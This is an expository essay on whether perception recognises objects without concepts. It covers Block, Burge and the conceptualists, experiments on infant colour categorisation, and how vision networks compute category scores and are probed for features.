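# Whether trained vision models need concepts to recognise objects

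## What recognition, concepts and vision networks are

Object recognition is the capacity to respond to a thing as a member of a category, for instance to a dog as a dog, even when its appearance changes with viewing angle or lighting. Humans and many other animals have this capacity. In some sense, vision networks have it too. These are computer systems that researchers train on a large collection of images and that can then name the objects in photographs outside that collection. Philosophers of perception have long disagreed about whether recognising something requires a concept of it, and vision networks add a new kind of case to that disagreement.

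Suppose a woman looks at a photograph of a brown dog asleep on a kitchen floor. Her visual system picks out edges and patches of brown and separates the dog's body from the tiles behind it, and within a fraction of a second she sees a dog. She may then think that this is a dog and that dogs should not eat chocolate. All parties agree that this thinking takes a concept of a dog, but they disagree about whether seeing the dog does too. The philosopher Ned Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, holds that vision can classify things without concepts, and so does Tyler Burge, on whose work Block builds. The conceptualists disagree. Their core idea, as Jake Quilty-Dunn puts it in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, is that concepts the perceiver possesses structure perceptual awareness itself.

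Suppose a vision network receives the same photograph as a grid of numbers. Successive layers of arithmetic transform those numbers into a score of, say, 0.94 for the word "dog". The process ends there, without any thought about chocolate. One could take this as recognition without concepts, which would fit Block's view. One could also say that whatever inside the network responds to dogs is already a concept of a dog, if a crude one, or deny that the network recognises anything in the sense that matters to either side. The choice depends largely on what "recognition" and "concept" mean, and philosophers and engineers use these words differently.

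### Discriminating, recognising and judging

To discriminate is to register a difference between two things, while to attribute is to represent a thing as having some property. Block illustrates the distinction with two simple devices. A see-saw tips when the weights on its ends differ, so it discriminates weights in a loose sense, but nothing in it represents the weight of either child. A photocell that fires when light strikes it does the reverse, signalling light without comparing anything. Animals can also be better at one than the other. The mantis shrimp, which has twelve kinds of photoreceptor where humans have three, is excellent at attributing colours quickly but poor at telling similar colours apart.

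Recognition requires a common response to things that differ. Block's clearest example is speech. Listeners hear a range of physically different sounds as the "d" sound, although most have never heard of a phoneme. They can detect some of the differences, but the sounds still share an audible quality. Recognition in this sense also doesn't require memory of an earlier encounter, so a dachshund can look like a dog to someone who has never seen a dachshund before.

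The ordinary word "recognise" also covers something more intellectual. In *Recognition is an Interface Between Perception and Cognition*, Greyson Abid argues that we bring sense impressions under our general knowledge by recognising types such as dogs or faces. Block instead says the word refers to both perceptual categorisation and categorical judgement based on perception. He grants that he can visually recognise a pipe wrench, but thinks he does so by seeing its shape and judging what kind of thing it is, without seeing it as a pipe wrench. So we can't tell from the fact that somebody recognises a dog whether they classified it by vision or by judgement.

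For Block, a judgement is a mental event that affirms something and can serve as a premise or conclusion in reasoning. Grammar offers a rough model of how it differs from a percept. In *Seeing-As in the Light of Vision Science*, Block follows Burge in writing the form of a percept as "that F". One element picks out an individual, and the other, the perceptual attributive, represents it as having a property or belonging to a kind. A judgement has the form "that is F", where "F" is a conceptual attributive, a predicate in a whole thought. "That brown dog" can fit the animal or fail to fit it, but nobody can deny it or infer anything from it until it becomes a claim.

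### Content, format and function

Any representation has a content, which is the way the world must be for the representation to be accurate, and a format, which is the structure of whatever carries the content. The two vary independently. English and Japanese sentences can both express the content that kittens are cute. The same sounds can also express different contents. In an example Block borrows from Donald Davidson, the English "Empedocles leaped" can sound the same as the German "Empedokles liebt", which means that Empedocles loves. Block thinks that perception has an iconic format, roughly a picture-like or map-like one, in which graded changes in the scene produce graded changes in the representation.

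A representation's function is the job it does in the system that contains it. Block gives the example of a machine that could be built so that pennies moving around in it served as premises and conclusions. The pennies would be propositional representations in that machine, but they aren't in someone's pocket. An item therefore has a function only relative to a system, so we cannot tell what function a pattern of activity in a network has without tracing what the rest of the system does with it.

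A concept, in Block's usage, is a representation whose nature is to serve in thought, reasoning and decision. Block illustrates the mistake of confusing a concept with the thing it represents by citing the sociologist Bruno Latour, who claimed that Ramses II could not have died of tuberculosis because Robert Koch discovered the bacillus only in 1882. A concept of tuberculosis came into existence in 1882, but the disease was far older. The definition also concerns what a thinker can do with the representation, not only what the thinker believes, so someone who merely hopes that horses are birds has the concept of a horse.

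Quilty-Dunn defends a rival account, the stored-symbol view, on which having the concept of a dog is having a certain symbol in memory, even if one can't call the symbol up and think about dogs with it. Block objects that something has to make the symbol mean dogs, and that only its function could. On his own account, when a limit on working memory, for instance, keeps a representation from performing its function, he would decide case by case whether it is a concept.

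Researchers who study the insides of networks often mean neither of these. For them a concept is a category with a human name and a set of labelled examples, such as five hundred photographs tagged "dog" and five hundred tagged as something else. "Dataset concept" is a better name for it, because researchers choose the category and its examples before they look at a network. Usage also varies in other fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* treats concepts as abstract parts of contents, not as things in anyone's head, although mastering one is a psychological achievement. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers who study animals sometimes ask whether an animal can learn an abstract category such as "same" or "different", and only some of them also require processing beyond the perceptual.

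Two cases separate the main senses of "concept". In the first, the software in a park-gate camera writes one particular symbol into memory whenever a dog of any breed walks past, but no other part of the software ever reads that symbol. On the stored-symbol view, the system has a concept of a dog if the symbol is of the right kind, but on Block's account it does not, because the system never uses the symbol to reason or decide. A researcher with the thousand tagged photographs would find that the software's activity sorts them correctly, and might well report that it "represents the concept dog". The second case is a zoologist, blind from birth, who has spent her career studying dogs. She has the concept in Block's sense and has the symbol in memory, but the photographs produce no response in her that could sort them.

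### Two distinctions that are easy to run together

Block classes contrast, spatial relations, motion, texture, brightness and colour as low-level properties because vision represents them first, as a direct product of the sense organs turning light into nerve signals, and builds its other representations from them. Shapes are at this level or slightly above it. High-level properties include being a face or some other recognisable object, one event causing another, and the approximate number of things in a group. Low-level and high-level states differ in which properties they represent.

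The difference between perceptual and conceptual lies in the kind of state that does the representing. The two cut across each other:

| | Low-level property | High-level property |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceptual state** | seeing a patch as red | seeing a face as a face |
| **Conceptual state** | judging that the patch is red | judging that this is a face |

The table has an entry in every cell because whether a property is low-level, like colour, or high-level, like being a face or a dog, does not settle whether its representation is conceptual. A person who wonders whether to paint the door red is using a concept of a low-level property. If Block is right about faces, vision can represent a face as a face before any concept of a face is used. Alex Byrne, Adam Pautz and Jesse Prinz are among those who would leave the upper right cell empty, at least for conscious perception, because they think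 that people see the shapes and colours and judge the rest.

There are at least three possible descriptions of what happens when somebody sees a face: vision may have represented a cluster of low-level properties, vision may have represented the high-level property of being a face, or a judgement may have contributed a concept. Block insists that only experiments can settle which is correct. Evidence that the response is to more than colour and shape counts against the first description but is compatible with the other two. Burge allows that vision might have attributives for a few biologically important properties, such as food and danger, but he and Block doubt that it has any for teacups. Dogs are a harder case than faces, because it is an open question whether vision has an attributive for them.

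"Nonconceptual" is also ambiguous, and the Stanford Encyclopedia traces the ambiguity to a paper by Richard Heck. The word can describe a content, meaning that concepts are not among its parts, or a state, meaning that a creature can be in it without possessing the concepts needed to describe its content correctly. Block applies the word to states, but his test is whether a concept helps to fix what the state represents. The woman in the kitchen has the concept of a dog, but her seeing the dog could still be nonconceptual if that concept doesn't help to fix what her seeing represents. José Luis Bermúdez has objected that this approach needs an explanation of why belief should depend on concepts when perception does not, and that a difference in their contents is the natural one. Block answers that belief and perception have different roles.

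### How a network turns an image into a score

A vision network receives a photograph as a block of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network converts these, layer by layer, into new numbers called activations. The computation at each layer depends on the network's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training.

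In a convolutional network, a layer consists of small filters that slide across the image. *Striving for Simplicity*, a 2014 paper, lists the layers of one such network.

Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering a square of 11 by 11 pixels. The layer moves each filter across the image four pixels at a time. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the results, and changes any negative sum to zero. The sums from one filter form a map of where the image contains that filter's pattern, which might be a slanting edge or a change from brown to white. Later layers apply filters to these maps, so their units can respond to combinations of patterns over larger areas.

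The last maps still have to become category scores. *Network In Network* (2013) describes the usual route of its day, which was to string the maps out into one long list and pass that through further layers connecting every value to every unit. It proposed something simpler, to average each map and use the averages. Averaging throws away position, so a dog gets much the same score in the left corner as in the right. The network in *Striving for Simplicity* ends this way, with an average for each of 1,000 categories. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores $s$ into probabilities that add up to one:

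$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With only three categories and scores of 4 for "dog", 1 for "wolf" and 0 for "sofa", the probability of "dog" is about 0.94.

The vision transformer adapts a design that had become standard for text to images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and treated each patch as a language model treats a word. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers. The network maps this list to a vector with a learned matrix, then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also places an extra vector, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image, at the front of the sequence.

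The sequence then passes through a stack of identical layers, twelve in the smallest version that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe and thirty-two in the largest. Each layer has two steps:

$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

LN rescales the numbers to keep them in a manageable range. MSA, or self-attention, updates each vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the vectors, and the weights depend on what the vectors contain. The vector for a patch of ear can therefore take in information from a patch of muzzle on the far side of the picture. The MLP is a small network that processes each vector separately. MSA and the MLP each add their results to the existing vectors. After the last layer, the class token's vector represents the whole image, and a classification head turns it into one score per category.

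Every layer of a convolutional network is built to relate neighbouring pixels and to detect a pattern in the same way wherever it occurs in the image. A vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images, but matched or beat them after training on collections of 14 million to 300 million.

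In both designs, one can separate the encoder, which turns an image into activations, from whatever uses those activations. To move a trained network to a new set of categories, Dosovitskiy and colleagues routinely removed the head, attached a new one with all its weights at zero, and trained further. The list of category names belongs to the head, and the encoder may or may not contain anything that corresponds to those names.

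The encoder's weights depend on what the training rewards. *A Comprehensive Study of Vision Transformers in Image Classification Tasks* (2023) describes training on labels as adjusting the weights to shrink the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct category. Training on images alone takes its target from the images themselves, such as a hidden part that the network has to fill in. Training on captions typically rewards the network for matching each image with its accompanying text.

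### Features, probes and interventions

A feature is a unit or a direction in a network's activations that varies with something in the image. A unit is a single number, such as one entry in the class token's vector. A direction is a weighted combination of many numbers. If $z$ is the vector and $v$ is a list of weights, the strength of the feature is $v \cdot z$. If this strength is high for photographs containing dogs and low for the rest, a researcher would naturally call it a dog feature. But the researcher has found only that it varies with dogs, and it might vary just as well with fur or collars.

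Researchers commonly look for such a direction by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. Dosovitskiy and colleagues effectively used a probe as a quick test of their encoders. They ran a small set of labelled images through the network and fitted a regression from the resulting vectors to targets of 1 for the right category and −1 for every other. A probe that succeeds on new images shows that the activations contain the information in a form a simple classifier can use, but it does not show that the network uses that information, since the probe was added by the researcher.

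An intervention tests whether the network uses a feature. The researcher changes the feature inside the network, leaves everything else as it was, and runs the remaining layers. With the kitchen photograph, the researcher could remove the dog direction from the activations at a middle layer, by subtracting from $z$ its component along $v$, and check whether the score for "dog" falls from 0.94. The researcher could also add the direction to the activations for a photograph of an empty kitchen and check whether the score rises. If the score changes, the output depends on that direction, which may mix several properties together. If the score does not change, the probe may have found information that later layers do not use, or the network may carry the same information along a second path that the researcher did not change.

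## The case that perception recognises without concepts

Even a successful intervention on a network's feature does not show whether the feature is a concept or something more basic. Tyler Burge and Ned Block hold that people and other animals have something more basic, a way of sorting things that belongs to perception and does not draw on thought. Burge defends this view with a theory of what perceptual states are, and Block adds evidence from experiments, mainly on infants who seem to see colours in categories months before they use those categories for much else.

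### Burge's levels of representation

Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, begins with states that only register information. Light strikes the retina, cells fire, and their firing correlates with something outside the animal and may have the function of doing so. An amoeba's response to light is of this kind. According to a review of his *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Burge thinks that calling the amoeba's state accurate when there is light and inaccurate when there isn't adds nothing to an explanation that mentions only the stimulus and the response. Some philosophers have credited thermostats with representations in much the same way.

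Perceptual states, by contrast, have accuracy conditions that psychologists need in their explanations. Many different scenes can produce the same pattern of light on a retina, as when a small dog nearby casts the same image as a large one further away. The visual system arrives at one scene through automatic processes that the perceiver does not carry out and could not describe. These processes follow laws that nothing in the system represents, just as the planets follow Kepler's laws without representing them. Sometimes the result is wrong, and the perceiver has an illusion. To explain the illusion, a psychologist has to say what the scene would have to be like for the perceptual state to be accurate.

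Burge takes the mark of perception to be constancy, the capacity to represent a thing or property as the same even when the stimulation it causes changes a great deal. If the brown dog gets up and walks into a shadow, the light that reaches the woman's eyes changes, but she still sees the same brown. As the dog walks away, its image on her retina shrinks, but the dog does not appear to shrink. Burge holds that constancies are enough for perception and conjectures that there is no perception without them.

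On this account, accuracy also differs from usefulness. An animal whose predator detector fires too often may do better than one whose detector is always right, if the false alarms happen to keep it strong and agile. Its state is then inaccurate but biologically successful. Burge uses such cases to argue against philosophers who hope to explain representation by biological function alone.

Above perception, Burge places a kind of cognition that also lacks concepts. Examples are the mental maps that animals use to navigate, which take input from perception but do not belong to any one sense, and perhaps some representations of magnitude. He also includes learned representations in long-term memory and certain operations on visual working memory. Above these is propositional thought, which starts with perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that this is round. These beliefs convert what perception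 supplies into a form that inference can use. Burge thinks the deepest divide in the mind is between propositional thought and everything below it.

### Why "that F" contains no concept

Burge gives the form "that F" to most pre-conceptual cognition as well as to perception. He emphasises that the attributive, "F", always works together with the element that singles out a thing. In "that brown dog", the words "brown dog" help to identify an animal that is present, and the whole phrase serves only to identify it.

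Unlike perceptual attributives, concepts can be used without helping to pick out anything in view, as "mammals" is in "cats are mammals". According to the Notre Dame review, Burge calls this "pure attribution" and considers the capacity for it essential to concepts. A perceptual attributive must stay tied to a context. The woman's visual system can attribute a shape to the animal on the floor, but it cannot represent that dogs in general have that shape, or leave open whether they do. On this account, visual perception consists of a large array of such context-bound attributions laid out in space. In *Perception*, Burge (2022) works out a formal semantics for this structure and explains how an iconic format can carry it.

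More than one attributive can represent the same property. For many shapes, people have a perceptual attributive, a pre-conceptual cognitive one, and a conceptual one. In Burge's view these are different psychological kinds, because they mark different abilities and fall under different psychological laws. A perceptual attributive and a concept would therefore be different representations even if they applied to exactly the same round plates. Only the concept could be used to infer that this plate will roll because round plates roll. Any perceptual attributive can have a conceptual counterpart, but some concepts, such as the concept of an economic recession, have no perceptual counterpart.

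Dogs are a less clear case than shapes, which perception can represent, or recessions, which it cannot. Besides food and danger, Burge expects the evidence eventually to favour perceptual attributives for bodies, faces, agency and some kinds of causation, though he calls most of these conjectures insecure. He sees no evidence of perceptual attributives for pianos or bird species. He suggests that an expert birdwatcher has learned to attend to certain shapes and group them in new ways, and then applies a non-perceptual representation of the species on that basis. He also says that representing something as a natural kind can depend on distinguishing what it looks like from what it is, which vision alone cannot do. Someone who understands that a wolf might look just like a dog can make this distinction.

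If "dog" is an attributive of that sort, vision does not supply it, but recognising a dog may still not always require a concept. Burge's middle level allows for a learned attributive in long-term memory that responds to dogs and never enters into propositional thought. A pigeon or a young child might recognise dogs in this way, without a perceptual attributive for dogs or a concept of them.

The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds this account too restrictive because it seems to imply that we never strictly perceive baseball bats or CD players and only form beliefs about them from their shapes and colours. The reviewer thinks that using our perceptual capacities could give us new perceptual attributives far beyond those we share with other mammals. Burge grants that this could happen in principle, but he objects that people who claim it has happened usually fail to rule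 out the ordinary explanations, which appeal to attention and memory. The dispute therefore depends on experiments that few researchers have done.

### Block's test and the missing connectives

Block reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a representation does. By his definition of a concept, an animal that perceives but never thinks, reasons or decides would have perception without concepts. His candidate is the solitary wasp, which repeats a fixed routine some forty times if an experimenter keeps disturbing it. Nobody has shown that it can learn from the consequences of its own actions (instrumental conditioning). Block admits that a critic can deny that the wasp perceives, or say that an insect that tracks, stings and stores its prey must have a concept of prey.

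The same test explains why Block applies "nonconceptual" to states rather than contents. The phrase "that circle" fits a thing exactly when the sentence "that is a circle" is true of it, so the two differ only in function. A percept and a thought could therefore share a content, although he doubts that they ever do, because people see far finer shades than they have concepts for.

Block doubts that the same item could serve as a percept at one moment and a concept at the next. George Berkeley thought that a mental image of a triangle with two equal sides could stand for triangles in general, provided that the thinker ignored the equality of the sides. Block replies that something in the system has to signal when to ignore the equal sides and when to take account of them. He suggests that this signal could count as part of the representation, which would make the percept and the concept two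 different items. He concedes that the choice between describing them as one item or two may depend on which description is more useful.

Block's more general argument concerns logic. Suppose someone reasons that the dog is in the kitchen or the garden, and it is not in the kitchen, so it is in the garden. Block argues that neither premise could be the content of a perception. One can see a flower as red, and so as a colour other than blue, but one cannot see it simply as not blue. A purple flower looks intermediate between red and blue, which is different from looking red-or-blue, since a purple thing is neither. Nor can one see a flower as having the conditional property of being blue if it is red. If perceptions can't have negations, disjunctions or conditionals as their content, they can't serve as premises of these kinds in reasoning.

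The philosopher Anya Farennikova's argument that people see absences, such as the absence of milk in the fridge or of the laptop they left on a café table, looks like a counterexample. Block responds with experiments on visual search. A circle with a line through it stands out among plain circles, but a plain circle does not stand out among circles with lines. Similarly, an orange object is easy to find among red ones, while a red object is hard to find among orange ones. The usual explanation is that people see the yellow in the orange but do not see the lack of yellow in the red. Block concludes that thought adds the absence to what people see. The inference is suggestive at best, because he allows that vision may represent some things that don't stand out.

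A critic might say that percepts are the simplest propositions, like "this is red", and that they lack logical structure only because the senses never deliver any. Block answers that the world offers plenty of material for it. For instance, one event may always follow another, which would give vision a reason to represent a conditional. Vision also represents much other structure, such as one cloud of dots being denser than another, or the average expression of a group of faces. A defender of perceptual propositions then has to explain why perception has so much other structure but no logical structure.

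This is a reasonable argument against the view that perception as a whole has the structure of thought. It is much weaker against a hybrid view such as Weak Conceptualism, which E. J. Green discusses in *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*. On this view, a person can see a particular shade of red without a concept, but needs one to see something as belonging to the category red. Green points out that perception could use the concept of red without using the concepts of "not" and "or". A concept must be able to combine with these in thought, but it doesn't have to do so every time it occurs.

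Block mentions an experiment in which a child sees one sticker go into one of two cups on the right and another go into a single cup on the left. Three-year-olds choose the left-hand cup, which certainly holds a sticker, only half the time. Block takes such results as modest evidence against disjunction in perception, since a child who could see alternatives would be expected to use them. But the results are at least as much evidence about the child's thinking. Jacob Beck (2023), in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, notes that infants and animals reason, plan and decide with very limited logical abilities. If missing connectives show that a state is nonpropositional, much of a young child's thinking may be nonpropositional too.

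### Where Block and Burge part company

Block once agreed with Burge that constancy separates perception from sensation, but he no longer does. Some constancy mechanisms already operate in the eye, so it is unclear how much constancy perception would require. People's scores on tests of colour constancy also vary widely, and nobody would say that those who do badly fail to perceive colours. A wine has a certain taste and smell for the person drinking it, even if it would taste different in slightly different circumstances. The Notre Dame review of Burge makes a related objection about salmon, which find their home stream partly by smell. Burge denies that this is perception, because the salmon's sense of smell doesn't determine the direction and distance of a smell's source. The reviewer thinks Burge has generalised too quickly from vision.

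Block also doubts that the noun-phrase model fits all perception, although he uses it to show that a state can attribute a property without being a proposition. He and Burge also disagree about mental maps, which Burge counts as cognition without concepts. Block thinks the brain's grid-cell system, which is involved in such maps, is largely conceptual. Accordingly, Burge draws his main boundary between propositional thought and everything else, while Block looks for a natural boundary between perception and cognition.

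Burge and Block therefore need to prove different things. Burge can treat a learned response to dogs as cognitive and still deny that it is conceptual. Block has to show that classification occurs within perception itself and that no concept helps to determine what it represents. His evidence for this comes mainly from colour perception.

### Infants who see colours in categories

Block argues that infants between about 6 and 11 months old see colours in categories without normally using colour concepts. On his timetable, perceptual categories for colour develop at 4 to 6 months and colour concepts start to develop at 11 to 12 months. The concepts that go with colour words start at around three years.

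People perceive colours in categories, as they do speech sounds such as "d". Wavelength changes smoothly across a rainbow, but people see bands, and two shades from different bands look more different than two shades that are equally far apart within the same band.

Infants can't describe what they see, so researchers measure where they look and for how long. Anna Franklin and her colleagues showed infants a coloured disk on a background of another colour. Infants tend to look at the disk if they can tell it from the background. They look at it sooner when the disk and the background fall in different categories, such as blue and green, than when both fall in the same category, even if the measured distance between the colours is the same.

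Another method shows an infant one colour repeatedly until it gets bored, then shows that colour beside a new one. If the infant prefers the new colour, it has treated the two as different. Skelton and colleagues (2017) used this method with infants of 4 to 6 months and found five categories, which Block describes as reddish, greenish, bluish, purplish and a group running from orangish brown to yellowish green. Four of the five boundaries roughly match common boundaries in the world's languages. Infants often show no preference between two shades in the same category, but they can still distinguish many such pairs side by side.

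The other half of the argument concerns how infants respond to changes of colour. Teresa Wilcox (1999) moved an object behind a screen just wide enough to hide it, and a different object came out on the other side. Infants of 4.5 months looked longer when a box went in and a ball came out, and by 7.5 months they also looked longer when a duck became a truck. Only at 11.5 months did they look longer when a red ball became a green one. Block takes this to mean that younger infants do not normally notice the change of colour. By noticing, he means something more than seeing, which involves some classification in cognition.

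He gives more weight to experiments that require working memory, because reasoning often depends on it. Tremoulet, Leslie and Hall (2000) showed 12-month-olds two objects that came out from behind a screen and went back, one at a time. When the screen rose, the infants looked longer if one object had changed shape, but not if it had changed colour. To notice the change in shape, they had to remember the first object for about four seconds while they watched the second.

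In similar experiments, infants saw one object appear on the left of a screen and another on the right, and researchers tested whether they expected to find two objects behind it. Infants under 12 months did so when the objects differed in shape or kind, but not when they differed only in colour. To test kind separately from shape, the researchers used objects of identical shape, one that came out by itself and one that came out in somebody's hand. Infants expected two objects in this case as well.

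Block adds an unpublished result from Jean-Rémy Hochmann's doctoral thesis. Pairs of objects appeared on a screen, and a colourful toy followed on one side. Twelve-month-olds learned to look towards that side when the clue was a matching shape, but showed no significant learning when it was a matching colour. The colours were shown under constant conditions, so poor colour constancy would not explain the failure. As Block says, a different method might have revealed an ability that this one missed.

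Colour remains hard for children long after this. In a 1980 study, Mabel Rice taught the words "red" and "green" to two- and three-year-olds who knew no colour words. Most needed more than 1,000 trials over several weeks.

### Concepts that infants might have and not use

Wilcox and her colleagues found that a little training changes the result. They showed infants a red cup being used to pour salt and a green cup being used to hammer a peg. After two rounds, 9.5-month-old infants looked longer when a red ball turned green. 7.5-month-old infants did so after three rounds.

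Beck thinks such quick learning would be hard to explain if the infants had to build colour concepts from nothing. They may already have had these concepts but seen no reason to apply them to the task. Shape is a better guide than colour to whether we are looking at the same object, and we can easily tell objects apart in a black-and-white photograph. In *Seeing fast and thinking slow* (2023), Chaz Firestone and Ian Phillips also briefly suggest that infants may be able to think about colours but not do so.

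Block replies that his argument doesn't need the concepts to be absent. By his test, a state can be nonconceptual even if the infant has the relevant concept, as long as the infant isn't using it. This is a good reply, and Beck accepts it for the argument about nonconceptual perception. He objects only that Block later writes as if the infants had no colour concepts at all, when he needs that stronger claim for an argument about consciousness. But the argument about nonconceptual perception now depends on whether a lack of surprise shows that no colour concept was active.

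Green argues that it does not. An infant might apply a concept of red to the first ball and a concept of green to the second without comparing them. Or it might notice the change and find it unimportant, since objects often seem to change colour as they move between light and shadow. In either case the infant would look no longer than usual, even though its colour concepts were active.

Green also cites an experiment that Block doesn't discuss. Kaldy and Blaser (2009) suspected that earlier studies had compared striking changes of shape with less striking changes of colour. They showed 9-month-olds pairs of objects and recorded which one the infants looked at first, and so found a difference in shape and a difference in colour that attracted them equally. A new group of 9-month-olds, who had not been trained to attend to colour, then saw an object go behind a screen for two seconds. When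 the screen went away, these infants looked longer if either the object's shape or its colour had changed. The effect of colour lasted for three trials, while the effect of shape faded after the first.

Block says that if colour is less salient than shape, this would explain why infants normally lack colour concepts and would not be an objection to his view. Kaldy and Blaser's result makes that reply hard to defend, because some untrained infants under 11 months evidently form expectations about colour. The result does not establish Green's view either. The colour changed from yellow to a redder hue, so an infant who remembered the exact shade could have been surprised without putting either object in a category. Green also assumes for the sake of argument that expectations about hidden objects involve concepts, which a follower of Burge could deny.

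The first half of Block's argument also faces a rival explanation. Green points out that the boredom method compares a new colour with a remembered one, so the categories might arise in memory. Block holds that brief sensory memory, which is not cognitive, would be enough for the task. The eye-movement experiments avoid this problem because the disk and the background appear together. But even in these experiments, infants may be sensitive to colour categories without representing them. Their visual systems might treat a few focal shades, such as a typical blue and a typical green, as especially likely, and shift every colour they process towards the nearest one.

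Suppose shades lie on a scale from 0 to 100, with a focal green at 20, a focal blue at 80 and the boundary at 50, and that vision shifts each shade a fifth of the way to its nearest focal shade. Shades 45 and 55, on either side of the boundary, become 40 and 60. Shades 55 and 65, both blue, become 60 and 68. Each pair started 10 apart, but the first now differs by 20 and the second by only 8. The infant would find a disk faster when its colour and its surroundings fall on opposite sides of the boundary, although nothing in the infant's visual system represents blue as such.

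Some evidence from adults fits this account. Bae and colleagues (2015) asked people to match a coloured square to a point on a colour wheel, and their answers leaned towards focal shades even while the square was still in view. The researchers attributed this bias to explicit categories but said they could not rule out a bias that arises without them. So far, the infant experiments make Block's view a serious possibility, but they don't show that infants represent colour categories in vision, or that colour concepts play no part when they see.

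### A patient whose naming and categorising came apart

People with colour agnosia have trouble naming colours or saying which colour a familiar object should have, although many see colours normally. Some cannot colour a drawing of a banana correctly but will immediately move their eyes to a yellow disk on a different background. Block uses such cases to argue that adults' colour perception stays nonconceptual even after they have acquired colour concepts.

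His most detailed case comes from Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues (2019). Their patient had been a car-paint expert for an insurance company before a stroke damaged language-related areas of his left hemisphere. He could name common objects and famous faces but had great difficulty naming colours other than black, white and grey. He sometimes worked out an answer by reasoning that a red sample was the colour of blood and so must be red. His general knowledge of colours was nearly intact. When told the names of 20 objects with typical colours, he gave the right colour for 16, saying for example that flamingos are pink.

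The researchers then showed him pairs of circles. Each circle had one colour in its upper half and another in its lower half, and they asked him to choose the circle whose two colours belonged to the same category. He scored at the low end of the normal range. How well he named particular colours did not predict how well he categorised them, or vice versa. The researchers concluded that the two abilities probably depend on different processes in the brain.

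This is good evidence that categorising colours does not depend on naming them, but it is less clear that it separates perception from concepts. The patient still had enough colour concepts to know about flamingos and to reason from blood to red, so the stroke may have damaged the route from seen colours to their names and left the concepts in place. The task also required him to compare two circles and choose one, which is a judgement. Block would say that the judgement relied on categories that vision had already supplied. A conceptualist could equally say that the patient used colour concepts to make it and lacked only the words.

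Recordings of brain activity give some support to Block's view. Hajonides and colleagues (2021) used electrodes on the scalp to work out which colours people were seeing. Nearly all the usable signal came from visual areas at the back of the head between 150 and 350 milliseconds after the colours appeared, with little or none from frontal areas. However, the researchers averaged over all the colours, and scalp electrodes are not the most sensitive way to record brain activity. The results also show where the brain holds information about colour, but not what it uses that information for.

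### From colours to faces and dogs

Firestone and Phillips think it is risky to generalise from infant colour vision to all vision, even if infants do see colours without concepts. Block agrees that the infant argument does not by itself show that people perceive objects or high-level properties without concepts. He chose colour because infants can see it but can do so little with it in thought. Young infants already show some cognitive abilities that involve number and causation, so he cannot draw the same contrast for those properties. Block says he has no direct argument that people perceive them without concepts.

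Block instead argues indirectly. If high-level perception used concepts, he would expect it to include logically complex percepts, but nobody sees a face as "masculine if angry". Green's point about connectives applies here too, because vision might use a concept of anger without using a concept of "if". Block also argues that high-level perception behaves much like low-level perception. For instance, long exposure to one facial expression alters how the next one looks. This similarity supports the claim that high-level states are perceptual, but it shows that they are nonconceptual only to someone who already accepts that no perception involves concepts.

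In an example closer to everyday recognition, the philosopher Susanna Siegel argues that pine trees look different after someone learns to recognise them. She thinks the best explanation is that the experience now represents them as pine trees. Block accepts that the experience changes but sees other possible causes. The learner may attend to different features of the leaves and branches, learning may have altered perceptual categories that are still nonconceptual, or the difference may lie in a judgement that accompanies the perception.

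Siegel replies to the last suggestion with the example of a forest that turns out to be a hologram. The viewer stops believing that pine trees are there, but the experience stays the same. Block answers that the viewer can still judge that there seem to be pine trees, and that this judgement survives the discovery. His answer is consistent with his position, but it makes the dispute hard to settle by describing experiences, since each side can attribute the same feeling to a different state.

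Block finally asks what a conceptualist gains. If colour perception is nonconceptual, anyone who thinks face perception is conceptual has to defend two kinds of perception. Block proposes a single kind, followed by a nearly automatic judgement. This is simpler, but the advantage depends on the colour case, which Green has put in doubt. Green also notes that a conceptualist could require concepts only for perceiving categories such as natural kinds, and not for perceiving colour and shape. The infant results would not count against that view.

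Block's argument relies on evidence that infants see something they can't yet use in thought. He has no comparable evidence that anyone sees a dog as a dog before being able to think about dogs, and this is a serious gap. People recognise dogs largely by shape, and what they recognise is a kind. Infants in Block's experiments used both shape and kind to form expectations long before they used colour.

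## The case that recognising an object requires a concept

Conceptualists hold that seeing a dog as a dog already uses the concept of a dog, so they are not surprised that nobody has found people who see dogs as dogs before they can think about dogs. *Observational Concepts* (2020) says that when we see a cat as a cat, being in this visual state depends on conceptualising her in a certain way.

Conceptualists differ over how much of vision is conceptual. Total Conceptualism, as Green describes it in *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, holds that a person needs a concept for every property they see, down to the exact shade of a wall. Its defenders have mostly argued from general considerations about seeing and believing. More recent conceptualists claim only that some of what vision produces is conceptual, and they argue from experiments.

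### Fodor's argument from seeing-as

Jerry Fodor, known for the hypothesis that people think in an inner language, argued for the stronger view in three steps, which Block paraphrases:

1. Nobody sees a thing without seeing it as something.
2. Nobody sees a thing as something without conceptualising it.
3. Nobody conceptualises a thing without concepts.

If all three claims are true, seeing is always conceptual. The third is nearly true by definition, and Block objects to the second. Fodor supported the second with perceptual constancy, which he thought required inference. For a dog to look the same size at two distances, the visual system must combine the size of the dog's image with an estimate of its distance, which resembles reasoning from two premises to a conclusion. If this is reasoning, the states involved should be built from concepts, as premises and conclusions are.

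Block replies that this is inference only in a metaphorical sense. Since Hermann von Helmholtz, psychologists have used "inference" for computations whose success depends on facts about the world, and a system can perform those without having concepts. Burge adds that people share some perceptual attributives with much simpler animals, even insects. Some insects are known to see, but we don't know whether they think, so Block concludes that no argument could establish Fodor's second step without empirical evidence.

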